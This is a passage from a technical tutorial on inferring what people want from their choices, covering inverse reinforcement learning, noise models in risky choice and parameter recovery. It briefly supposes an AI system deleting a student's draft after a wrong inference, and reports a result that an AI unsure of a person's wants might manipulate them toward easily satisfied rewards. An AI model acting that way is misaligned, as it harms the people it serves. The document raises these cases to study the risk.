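Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that their result still holds if complexity includes a program's running time. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in one of the two. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but a modeller could get around this by using the indifferent planner for Ruth's mornings and the greedy one for her nights.

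### What it takes to separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a person's real interest or as a mistake. There are several ways around the theorem, and each relies on such an assumption.

The most familiar approach is to trust ordinary judgement. Anyone who saw Ruth put salt in her tea would think she had meant to reach for the sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements all the time and often reach the same ones. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone. Using these judgements means assuming that whatever people agree to call a mistake really is one. That is easy to accept for the salt,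 but people may not agree on whether the wine was a mistake.

A modeller can also learn someone's biases from tasks where the person's goal is known, then look for the same biases in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated people who moved around a grid with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One simulated person planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how the simulated people planned, and the researchers then measured how much of the available reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

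| What the method assumed about the planner | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| It plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| It plans well but chooses by the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Nothing specific, but it learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| It is close to perfect, with the details learned alongside the rewards | 86.4% |
| Nothing, with everything learned alongside the rewards | 2.6% |

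The last row illustrates the theorem. The version that made no assumption about how well people plan inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. After the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. It also predicted best for all five biased people without added noise. A modeller who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

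All the versions that learned a planner assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The two successful ones also needed a normative assumption, either that people are close to rational or that somebody knows what they want in some tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies on known wants even more directly. It uses examples with known rewards to learn to infer rewards straight from behaviour, and it comes close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers choose the true rewards in a simulation, but with real people someone has to decide what the people in the training examples wanted.

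Sometimes that decision is easy. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a professional tennis player who is serving wants only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could then infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The assumption would be wrong for a player who was saving energy for the next set.

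Another approach is to change how well people pursue their goals while assuming the goals stay the same. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrate a task, then give more demonstrations after researchers direct their attention to features that the first ones left unclear. The method fits a single reward function to all the demonstrations but allows the features people attend to to differ between the two rounds. If someone came to care about a feature because a researcher pointed it out, the method would wrongly treat that feature as one they had always cared about but neglected. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 proof that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors, again only if the experts want the same things.

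Some researchers explain biases as the best use of limited thinking power. On this view, many apparent mistakes are shortcuts that worked well in the environments where people evolved, and a modeller could use a theory of good shortcuts to work out which planners are likely. Ruth might pour wine out of habit because reconsidering the choice every evening takes effort. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult. They also object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they say is certainly false. A shortcut that helped Ruth's ancestors have more children may not help her get what she wants.

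Evidence about what goes on inside a person might separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think the cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

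If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This settles the question only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really does represent that. Human brains have no such labels, so an observer of Ruth's brain would have to assume which signals represent what she wants and which represent only what she is about to do.

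The same kind of assumption determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising campaign gets Ruth to drink wine at lunch as well. She may have discovered something she likes, or the campaign may have made her act against her own interests, and her behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system that tries to satisfy a person's wants, but is slightly unsure what they are, might expect to do better by pushing the person towards behaviour that suits some unlikely but easily satisfied reward function.

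### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Some of the errors in the planner that modellers choose end up in the reward function they infer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that inferred rewards can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a traveller never takes the night bus because they don't know it exists, a model that doesn't account for what they know may represent them as disliking buses.

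*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the standard planners tolerate, assuming unlimited data. It does this both for a modeller who only wants to find the best policies for the person and for one who wants to rank all policies from best to worst.

| Assumed planner | Errors that still give the best policies | Errors that still give the full ranking |
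|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't give the full ranking |
| Softmax choice between actions, each valued as if the person will act perfectly afterwards | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Softmax choice by a person who gets a bonus for varying their choices | No simple description | A wrong size for the bonus |

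The second row shows that if people's mistakes are scattered, the modeller can get the size and pattern of the noise wrong and still find the best action. This doesn't help if Ruth drinks wine on most nights when tea would be better for her, because the model treats whatever she does most often as best. With all of these planners, the modeller still needs the correct discount factor and correct assumptions about the effects of actions.

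That analysis counted any difference from the true answer, however small, as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then measured how wrong the inferred rewards could be. Its scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions score about 0.5.

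They proved that no planner whose choices vary smoothly with the rewards can guarantee a score below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly off. Suppose one person values tea above wine by 0.001 and another values wine above tea by the same amount. With β at 1, the first chooses tea 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. A tiny error in the observed policy is enough to mistake one for the other, and because their rankings are opposite, the score is then 1. This mistake would hardly matter to either person if these were their only choices. But excluding small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because in sequences of choices, reward shaping can make rewards large while leaving the real preference just as weak.

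They also proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no score below 0.5 is guaranteed. For example, suppose a person in the two towns has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.9 for each choice that leads to B, so they choose B 71% of the time. A modeller who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could fit that behaviour perfectly with rewards of 890.9 for moving to B, −109.1 for staying there, −1,000 for leaving and 0 for staying in A. These are the true rewards plus shaping, with a potential of 1,000 for B. At the true discount factor, the shaping doesn't cancel out and leaves a penalty of 10 for each choice that leads to B. Someone with those rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 would choose B about one year in 9,000.

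Few modellers would accept rewards that large. With a potential of 10 for B, the remaining penalty would be only 0.1, and the person would choose B in 69% of years instead of 71%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a planner fail. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some failures, as long as the true one isn't excluded.

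Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also prove that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The person prefers low numbers but has an enormous bias towards a tiny range around 1, which is the only number in the modeller's data, so the modeller concludes that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly where the data are.

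Their positive result covers reward functions that depend on a few unknown numbers, θ. If θ̂ is the modeller's estimate, then on average

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/*c*)·D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Under this bound, the largest possible error in the rewards falls steadily as the planner improves. The bound requires that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

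The guarantee can also be weak. Hong and colleagues derive an upper bound on D for people whose discount factor differs from the assumed one. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6. For comparison, mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 99% of the time gives a divergence of only 1.6.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tried to infer the pad's position using planners that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The error shrank as the planner got closer to the imitation. This was a fairly easy test, because there was only one unknown number and each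 improvement to the planner mixed in more of the imitation of the players' actual behaviour. A modeller with a mistaken theory of why people crash might not see the same steady improvement.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also point out that two reward functions can have similar numbers but opposite rankings. Both sets of results can be correct, because small errors in the planner do limited damage if the modeller has good reasons to fix everything about the rewards except a few numbers, but can be disastrous if the rewards could be anything.

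Choosing the right type of bias may matter more than getting its exact strength right. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), inference was very poor when the modeller assumed softmax choice for people who had some other, systematic bias. It was often much better when the modeller assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A modeller who assumes that students underestimate how long work takes would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who assumes that students overvalue immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system acting on the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

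## Choose a model of the noise in choices

A student who always underestimates how long work takes is biased in the same direction every time. People's choices also vary for no reason an observer can see. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) reports that people who face the same pair of lotteries twice make the same choice only about 75% to 85% of the time. A modeller has to explain this variation somehow, and different explanations lead to different conclusions about what the person wants.

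### Slips, noisy utilities and changing tastes

The simplest model of noise is the occasional slip, which economists call a tremble. The person knows which option they prefer, but with probability *e* they pick at random. With two options, half of these random picks land on the preferred one on average, so the person chooses the worse option with probability *e*/2. This rate is the same whether they prefer one option slightly or strongly.

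Other models add the noise to utility. At each choice, every option's utility goes up or down by a random amount, and the person takes whichever total is higher. If the random amounts follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the result is the logit or softmax rule. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit rule,

P(*a*) = Φ((U(*a*) − U(*b*)) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number and σ sets the size of the noise. The two rules give very similar curves. Under both, people often pick the worse option when the gap in utility is small and rarely do so when it is large.

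In a random parameter model, the person's tastes vary from moment to moment. Someone may dislike risk more in the morning than in the evening, but each choice is the best one given their tastes at the time. The person never makes a mistake in this model, whereas a slip is always a mistake. Choosing between this model and one with slips therefore depends partly on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

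Suppose the buyer from the first section takes the $4 ticket 30% of the times it is offered. The table shows three models that fit this exactly. In the slip model, the buyer picks at random 60% of the time. In the logit model, utility is measured in dollars and β is 1. In the model with changing tastes, the utility of an amount *x* is *x*^*a*, and *a* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.

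| Model of the noise | What the ticket is worth to the buyer | Buys at $1 | Buys at $4 | Buys at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Anything below $4 | 70%, if it is worth more than $1 | 30% | 30% |
| Logit | $3.15 | 90% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Changing tastes | $2.47 at the average taste | 71% | 30% | 0.1% |

The logit buyer values the ticket well above its average return of $2.50 and seems to like risk. The buyer with changing tastes is usually close to neutral about risk. Offers at other prices would help distinguish the models, since only a buyer who slips would still pay $10 three times in ten. But β and the spread of tastes are assumptions too, and other values would bring the last two rows closer together.

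### What happens when researchers swap the choice rule

In *Models of stochastic choice and decision theories* (2010), Blavatskyy and Pogrebna combined seven theories of choice under risk with five models of noise and fitted every combination to data. Changing the noise model significantly changed both the estimates for a given theory and the ranking of the theories by fit.

*Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons* (Zilker, 2022) shows how this can happen. One example is a choice between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, both expected utility and prospect theory favour the $4 lottery, but prospect theory favours it more strongly. If people pick the worse option 10% of the time, however much better the other option is, both theories predict that they will take the $4 lottery 90% of the time, so no amount of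 data on this choice can separate the theories. Under a logit rule, expected utility predicts 53% and prospect theory predicts 64%.

Zilker then simulated people who followed one theory or the other, using 100 questions of this sort and 100 answers to each, and compared the theories using a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. With slips as the assumed noise, the evidence was negligible whichever theory had produced the data. With logit noise in both the simulation and the analysis, the Bayes factor favoured the right theory. But when the simulated people followed expected utility with occasional slips and the analysis assumed logit noise, the typical Bayes factor favoured prospect theory by more than a trillion to one, even though these people had weighted every probability correctly.

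The likely reason is that people whose only errors are slips choose just as consistently when two options are close in value as when they are far apart. A logit model can explain this consistency only by enlarging small differences in value, and prospect theory's weighting curve lets it do so. A researcher with real data would see overwhelming evidence for distorted probabilities, with no warning that the choice rule had produced it.

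### Random answers that look like distorted probabilities

Noise can produce the same illusion in a plain average. Suppose people value lotteries that pay $25 or nothing by marking an amount on a scale from $0 to $25. Four-fifths of the answers equal the lottery's average return exactly. The rest are random and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so they average $12.50. For a 10% chance of winning, the average answer is

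0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50.

For a 90% chance, the average is 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50, which is $2 too low. The average is right only at 50%, where random and careful answers have the same mean.

An analyst working from these averages would conclude that people treat a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%, even though nobody distorted a probability. The 1992 formula gives a 10% chance a weight close to 18%, but it gives a 90% chance a weight of only 71%, so random answers at this rate would explain less of the pattern at the high end.

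The median stays at $2.50, because more than half of the answers to the first question are exactly that amount. The similar figure that Tversky and Kahneman found earlier for a 10% chance was a median, so making a fifth of the answers random could not have produced it if all the others had equalled the lottery's average return.

The median is less reliable when careful answers also vary. In the example, nine-tenths of the random answers lie above $2.50, so the overall median falls at about the 60th percentile of the careful answers, not the 50th. If the careful answers are widely spread, this can shift the median noticeably. The same arithmetic is at issue in the dispute over Oprea's riskless lotteries, discussed under the design of tasks.

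### Two levels of risk aversion with the same choices

Random answers mislead an analyst who ignores noise. A standard model that includes noise can mislead as well. Economists often write utility as

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* measures risk aversion and the logarithm of *x* takes over at *r* = 1. A person with *r* = 0 is neutral about risk, and a higher *r* means a stronger dislike of it.

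Suppose two people, one with *r* = 2 and the other with *r* = 1.15, each choose between 10 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 5. At *r* = 2, the utility of an amount *x* is −1/*x*. The sure 10 has a utility of −0.1 and the lottery has a utility of ½(−0.05) + ½(−0.2) = −0.125, a gap of 0.025. At *r* = 1.15, the gap is also about 0.025. Under a logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on this gap, so the two people have nearly the same probability of taking the sure 10, despite their very different attitudes to risk.

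The table uses β = 50 for the logit rule. Its last two columns measure the gap in money and give the prediction of a model in which *r* itself varies.

| Risk aversion *r* | Gap in utility | Takes the sure 10 (logit) | 10 minus the lottery's certainty equivalent | Takes the sure 10 (changing tastes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1.15 | 0.0255 | 78% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 1.44 | 0.0387 | 87% | 0.99 | 75% |
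| 2 | 0.0250 | 78% | 2.00 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 50% | 4.06 | Over 99.9% |

As *r* increases, the logit probability of choosing the sure 10 rises to 87% and then falls back. According to this model, a person with a risk aversion of 5 is almost as likely to choose the lottery as a sure 10, even though they would accept less than 6 in place of the lottery. If someone takes the sure 10 every time, no value of *r* fits well unless β rises too.

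Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that this happens with every pair of lotteries in which one is riskier, meaning that people with low risk aversion prefer it and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. Beyond some level of risk aversion, which depends on the pair, people in the model become more likely to take the riskier lottery as their risk aversion increases. The proof covers this utility function and the other standard one, in which risk aversion does not depend on wealth. It holds for any noise that affects each option's utility independently and with the same distribution.

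As *r* grows, the utilities of all amounts above 1 shrink towards zero. The difference in utility between any two lotteries shrinks too, so the probability of choosing the safer lottery approaches one half. But at some lower *r* that probability was already above one half, so it must fall at some point as *r* increases.

The turning point even depends on the unit of currency. It is about 1.44 when the prizes are in dollars and about 1.15 when the same prizes are in cents. Apesteguia and Ballester show that as the amounts grow, the turning point approaches the level at which the person is indifferent, which is 1 here.

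Their remedy is to put the noise in the taste. The person draws a slightly different *r* for each choice and takes the sure 10 whenever the draw exceeds 1. If the draws follow a logistic distribution around the person's usual *r*, then

P(sure 10) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(*r* − 1))),

where a higher λ means steadier tastes. This probability always rises with *r*. The last column of the table uses λ = 2.5, which is close to the value that Apesteguia and Ballester estimated from 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. Someone who takes the sure 10 on 78% of occasions now has a single risk aversion, about 1.5.

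In its pure form, this model predicts that people never choose an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, but they sometimes do. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore add a small probability of choosing by mistake. On the Danish data, the estimated average risk aversion was 0.66 under noisy utility and 0.75 under changing tastes. For the 20% of people who chose the safer option most often, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

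Those figures come from estimates in which the amount of noise could differ between the cautious group and the whole sample. When Apesteguia and Ballester instead gave the cautious group the whole sample's noise level, they estimated the group's risk aversion at 0.71 with noisy utility and 1.92 with changing tastes. Most of the error in the noisy-utility estimate therefore came from assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise in utility, even though the scale of utility changes with *r*.

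The same reversal can also occur when people choose between earlier and later payments. It rarely matters there, because with the payments in the Danish experiment it would begin only at a discount rate of 425% a year. The two models gave nearly the same estimates of impatience, 27% and 26% a year.

### How far the criticism goes

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but think it is too strict. For example, suppose one lottery gives an even chance of 20 or 5, and a riskier one replaces the 20 with an even chance of 19 or 21. A moderately risk-averse person minds the added risk. An extremely risk-averse person thinks about little except the 5, which is the same in both lotteries, and so hardly cares which one they get. It is then reasonable for their probability of choosing the safer lottery to be closer to one half. A model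 with changing tastes predicts that they will choose the safer lottery almost every time, because choices in that model depend on which lottery is better but not on how much better it is.

Keffert and Schweizer propose measuring the strength of a preference in money. For the sure 10, the money column of the table rises steadily with risk aversion, so the fall in the logit probability is an artefact. Applying a logit rule to certainty equivalents would avoid it. This fix works whenever one option is certain, but it can fail with two risky options and this utility function. Keffert and Schweizer construct a more general measure for such cases.

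In *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, Wilcox (2008) had earlier proposed a contextual utility model, which divides the gap in utility by the distance between the utilities of the best and worst prizes on offer. For the sure 10, this gives 0.026 at *r* = 1.15 and 0.167 at *r* = 2, clearly separating the two people. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the model does not solve the problem for lotteries with more than three possible outcomes.

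Keffert and Schweizer also fitted the Danish data person by person. When they assumed one noise level for everybody, the standard model's estimates of risk aversion were squeezed into a narrow range. When they let the noise level vary between people, the estimates mostly agreed with those of the rival models. In *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulation. If a modeller estimates β together with *r*, β absorbs changes in the scale of utility. Distortions can return if the questions differ in scale and the modeller assumes the same noise for all of them.

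Estimating β for each person makes it harder to estimate their risk aversion, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Olschewski and colleagues give an example with two questions from a set that researchers often use. In the first, people choose between lottery A, which pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, and lottery B, which pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. In the second, they choose between lottery C, which pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, and lottery D, which pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45. A risk-averse person with utility *x*^0.8 and a β of 0.12 chooses B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time. So does a risk-seeking person with utility *x*^1.2 and a β of 0.0188. Their exact probabilities differ slightly, so the two people are not observationally equivalent, but no realistic number of answers to these questions would be enough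 to tell them apart.

A modeller also cannot read β as a measure of how careful someone is. Suppose the same two people both have a β of 1, and each can choose between an even chance of 80 or 20 and a sure amount that is 2 less than the lottery is worth to them. Olschewski and colleagues calculate that the risk-averse person takes the lottery 68% of the time and the risk-seeking person 99% of the time. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, find similar trade-offs in models of memory and categorisation, and report that a different model of the noise can reduce them. A modeller can simulate people with known tastes to check how serious the trade-off is for a particular set of questions.

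### How errors linked intelligence to risk aversion

Several experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that such people simply make more errors, and that the design of the experiments made those errors look like risk aversion.

Researchers usually measure risk aversion with a price list. Each row offers a choice between a safer lottery and a riskier one, and the riskier one improves from row to row. People should start with the safer lottery and switch at some point, so researchers use the number of safe choices as the measure. In the first list that Andersson and colleagues used, the safer lottery was always an even chance of 30 or 50 Danish kroner. The riskier one was an even chance of 5 kroner or a larger prize, which rose from 60 to 220 kroner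 over ten rows. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices in this list and then switches.

Now suppose this person picks at random with probability *e* in each row. They take the safer lottery with probability 1 − *e*/2 in two rows and *e*/2 in the other eight, so the expected number of safe choices is

2(1 − *e*/2) + 8(*e*/2) = 2 + 3*e*.

The errors make them look risk averse because an error can add a safe choice in more rows than it can remove one. For someone who would make *k* safe choices without errors, the same calculation gives an expected number of *k* + (5 − *k*)*e*, so errors pull the expected number towards 5, the middle of the list.

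Andersson and colleagues therefore wrote a second list with different prizes, in which people switch later. Someone with a risk aversion of 0.25, about the average in the experiment, makes three safe choices in the first list and six in the second. If this person answers a fifth of the rows at random, the expected numbers become 3.4 and 5.8, so they look more cautious in the first list and less cautious in the second.

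The subjects came from a random sample of Danish adults and took part online. They had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles, each of which involved completing a pattern of symbols. Excluding people who chose the same side in every row left 1,756 subjects for the first list and 1,142 for the second. People with higher puzzle scores made fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and more in the second (+0.114). Among the 905 people who completed both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. If ability were really linked to a stable taste for risk, the correlation should keep the same sign when the prizes change.

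Andersson and colleagues then pooled the lists and fitted a model with contextual utility and probit noise. When the model gave everyone the same noise, higher scores went with slightly lower risk aversion. When the model let noise vary with ability, age, education and other traits, people with higher scores made less noisy choices, and the link with risk aversion was no longer statistically significant. The pattern held with logit-type noise, with added slips and with a more flexible utility function. The estimated link was still half its former size, so a small real link could exist, but the original evidence for one largely disappears.

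The opposite happened with age, which had no significant link with risk aversion until the model let noise vary. Older people then appeared less risk averse. Their noisier choices had hidden the difference. Links between risk aversion and personality hardly changed, which suggests that the estimates of risk aversion were measuring something besides error.

As with the ticket buyer, the choice of model matters in practice. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. That may suit them if they dislike risk more than others do, but if they stay out of the stock market because they find the choice confusing, clearer information could leave them better off.

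### Measure the noise and test whether it matters

Repeating some questions is the most direct way to measure noise. In the example with the $0 to $25 scale, 80% of answers were careful, so 64% of people would give the careful answer both times (0.8 × 0.8), and the square root of that share recovers the 80%. If people pick the worse of two options with probability *w*, independently each time, they repeat their choice with probability 1 − 2*w*(1 − *w*). If slips were the only noise, the agreement rates of 75% to 85% in past experiments would mean that people pick the worse option 8% to 15% of the time.

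Repeating both close and easy questions also helps to distinguish slips from noisy utilities. With slips, repeated answers differ equally often on both kinds of question, while with noisy utilities they differ much more often on the close ones. Repetition can't detect some errors. A person who misreads a question the same way twice gives consistent answers, and so does a person who remembers the earlier answer and copies it.

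A modeller can also change the task so that noise affects the answers differently. If the scale for the 10% chance ran from $0 to $5, random answers would average $2.50 and leave the mean where it was, while people who really value the ticket at $4.50 could still say so. If the average falls from $4.50 to $2.50 on the shorter scale, random answers are a good explanation of the original excess, but not the only one, because careful people who are unsure may also be drawn towards the middle of whatever scale they see. With price lists, a modeller can do the same by using a pair like the Danish ones, in which the same person switches early in one list and late in the other.

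The last check is to refit the model with a different choice rule and keep everything else the same. Slips, logit and changing tastes are a reasonable minimum, with the amount of noise free to differ between people. Adding slips to a logit rule is easy:

P(*a*) = (1 − *e*) / (1 + exp(−β(U(*a*) − U(*b*)))) + *e*/2.

Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, explain why this helps. Standard fitting methods score a model by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each choice, so a single stray choice with a predicted probability near zero can outweigh many good predictions. With *e* at 5%, no choice has a probability below 2.5%, which limits how much one stray choice can lower the score. In their simulations, stray answers in as few as 5% of trials could distort the estimates, especially of β.

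A conclusion is robust to the choice of noise rule if it keeps its sign and rough size under every rule that fits the choices about equally well. The supposed link between ability and risk aversion did not hold once noise could differ between people. When a result depends on the rule, the modeller should report the range of answers or collect the repeated choices that would favour one rule. Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks if they share an assumption, such as that everyone understood the question. Agreement also doesn't show whether variation in a person's choices is error or a real change in what they want. Someone who buys the ticket on three days out of ten may be making a mistake on those days, or may feel like gambling.

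## Test the fitting method on simulated people

Olschewski and colleagues described a cautious person and a risk-seeking person who give almost the same answers to two lottery questions. A fitting method could easily mistake one for the other, and with real subjects nobody would notice, because nobody knows their true tastes. Modellers can check for this error by simulating people whose tastes they know. They write a program that chooses according to a model, give it the questions that the real subjects will answer, fit the resulting choices, and check whether the estimates match the values set in the program.

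*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends running these simulations before the experiment as well as after it. If the earlier simulations show that the planned questions can't give an answer, researchers can still change them.

### Recover parameters the modeller chose

In parameter recovery, the modeller fits the same model that produced the simulated choices. Repeating the test with many sets of parameter values shows how closely the estimates follow the true values and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

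Suppose the modeller simulates 1,000 offers at $4 to the logit buyer from the previous section, who values the lottery ticket at $3.15 and has a β of 1. A buyer who values the ticket at $2.30 and has a β of 0.5 would accept equally often. A fitting program will still report one pair of values, but which pair may depend only on where its search began. The recovery test fails because all the offers were at one price, not because the fitting method is faulty. If the modeller adds offers at $1, the first buyer accepts 90% of them and the second only 66%, so the method can tell them apart.

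Wilson and Collins use a task in which people have to learn. A person makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines, which pay out 20% and 80% of the time, without knowing those chances. In a standard model, the person keeps a value *Q* for each machine and updates it after each play:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The difference *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each result moves the value. The softmax rule then turns the two values into choices.

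Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 such learners and fitted the model to each. The estimates were fairly accurate when β was between 1 and 10, and less so outside that range. Once a learner knows the machines' true chances, the gap in value is 0.6. A learner with a β of 10 then picks the better machine 99.8% of the time, and one with a β of 20 picks it 99.999% of the time, so 1,000 choices are hardly enough to tell them apart. A learner with a β of 0.1 picks it only 51.5% of the time, so its choices barely depend on what it has learned. A modeller should therefore run the test with parameter values similar to those the method finds in real people.

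Errors in two parameters can also offset each other. If both machines start with a value of 0 and the first play wins, the log odds of choosing that machine again are α × β. The chance of choosing it again is therefore 73% whether α is 0.2 and β is 5, or α is 0.5 and β is 2. After a second win the chances are 86% and 82%, so distinguishing the two learners takes a longer record. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, fitted a related model to 140 students and found a correlation of −0.87 between the estimates of α and β. Such a correlation may come from the fitting rather than from the students. To check, a modeller can simulate learners whose α and β are unrelated and see whether the estimates are still correlated.

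Leaving a parameter out of a model can make the estimates of the other parameters worse, even if the omitted parameter is of no interest itself. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a slight preference for the machine on the left. A model without that preference gave poor estimates of α and β because it treated the bias as noise. Adding the preference to the model greatly improved the estimates.

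### Two fitting methods with different answers

Most fitting programs search for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. A search can stop at a set of values that fits better than any nearby set but isn't the best overall, so Wilson and Collins advise running it from many starting points and keeping the best result. Even then, very different parameter values may fit almost as well.

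In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues compared Nelder–Mead, a search routine that psychologists commonly use, with a neural network trained to estimate the parameters. They applied both methods to ten datasets in which humans or animals chose between uncertain rewards. The methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameter estimates, a problem the researchers call parameter ambiguity. Two laboratories could use the same model and dataset, report different learning rates for the same people, and be unable to settle the disagreement by comparing how well their estimates fit the data.

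The researchers therefore compared the methods in other ways. The network's estimates lost less accuracy on choices not used in the fitting, and its predictions changed less when the estimates were altered slightly. Its estimates also agreed better when the same subject did the task again. That agreement would mean little alone, since a method that gave everybody the same learning rate would also give the same estimate both times. More convincingly, the network was better at recovering known parameters from small amounts of simulated data. But that test, like every recovery test, assumes that the model being fitted is the one that produced the choices.

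Recording more than the choices can reduce the ambiguity. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* (Ballard and McClure, 2019) recommends fitting reaction times along with choices. A slow choice may have been a much closer call than a quick one, but the two can look identical in a list of choices.

### See which model wins when each one is true

Model recovery tests whether a method picks the model that generated the data. The modeller simulates data from every candidate model, fits every candidate to each simulated dataset, and uses a confusion matrix to count how often the method picks each candidate for each generating model.

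The method needs a rule for choosing a winner, because a model with more parameters can nearly always fit the same data more closely. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k*·ln(*T*) − 2·ln(*L*),

where *k* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of choices and *L* is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values. The lowest score wins. With 1,000 choices, an extra parameter has to make the data about 32 times more probable to pay for itself.

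They simulated five kinds of people playing the slot machines, 100 of each. The first kind chose at random. The second repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss, but occasionally chose at random. The third were learners of the kind described above. The fourth were repeaters, who tended to choose whatever they had chosen recently and ignored wins and losses. The fifth combined learning with repeating. Each row of the table shows how often each model came out best when the data came from one of these groups.

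| True model | Random wins | Win-stay, lose-shift wins | Learner wins | Repeater wins | Learner-repeater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learner | 34% | 12% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeater | 35% | 9% | 0% | 54% | 1% |
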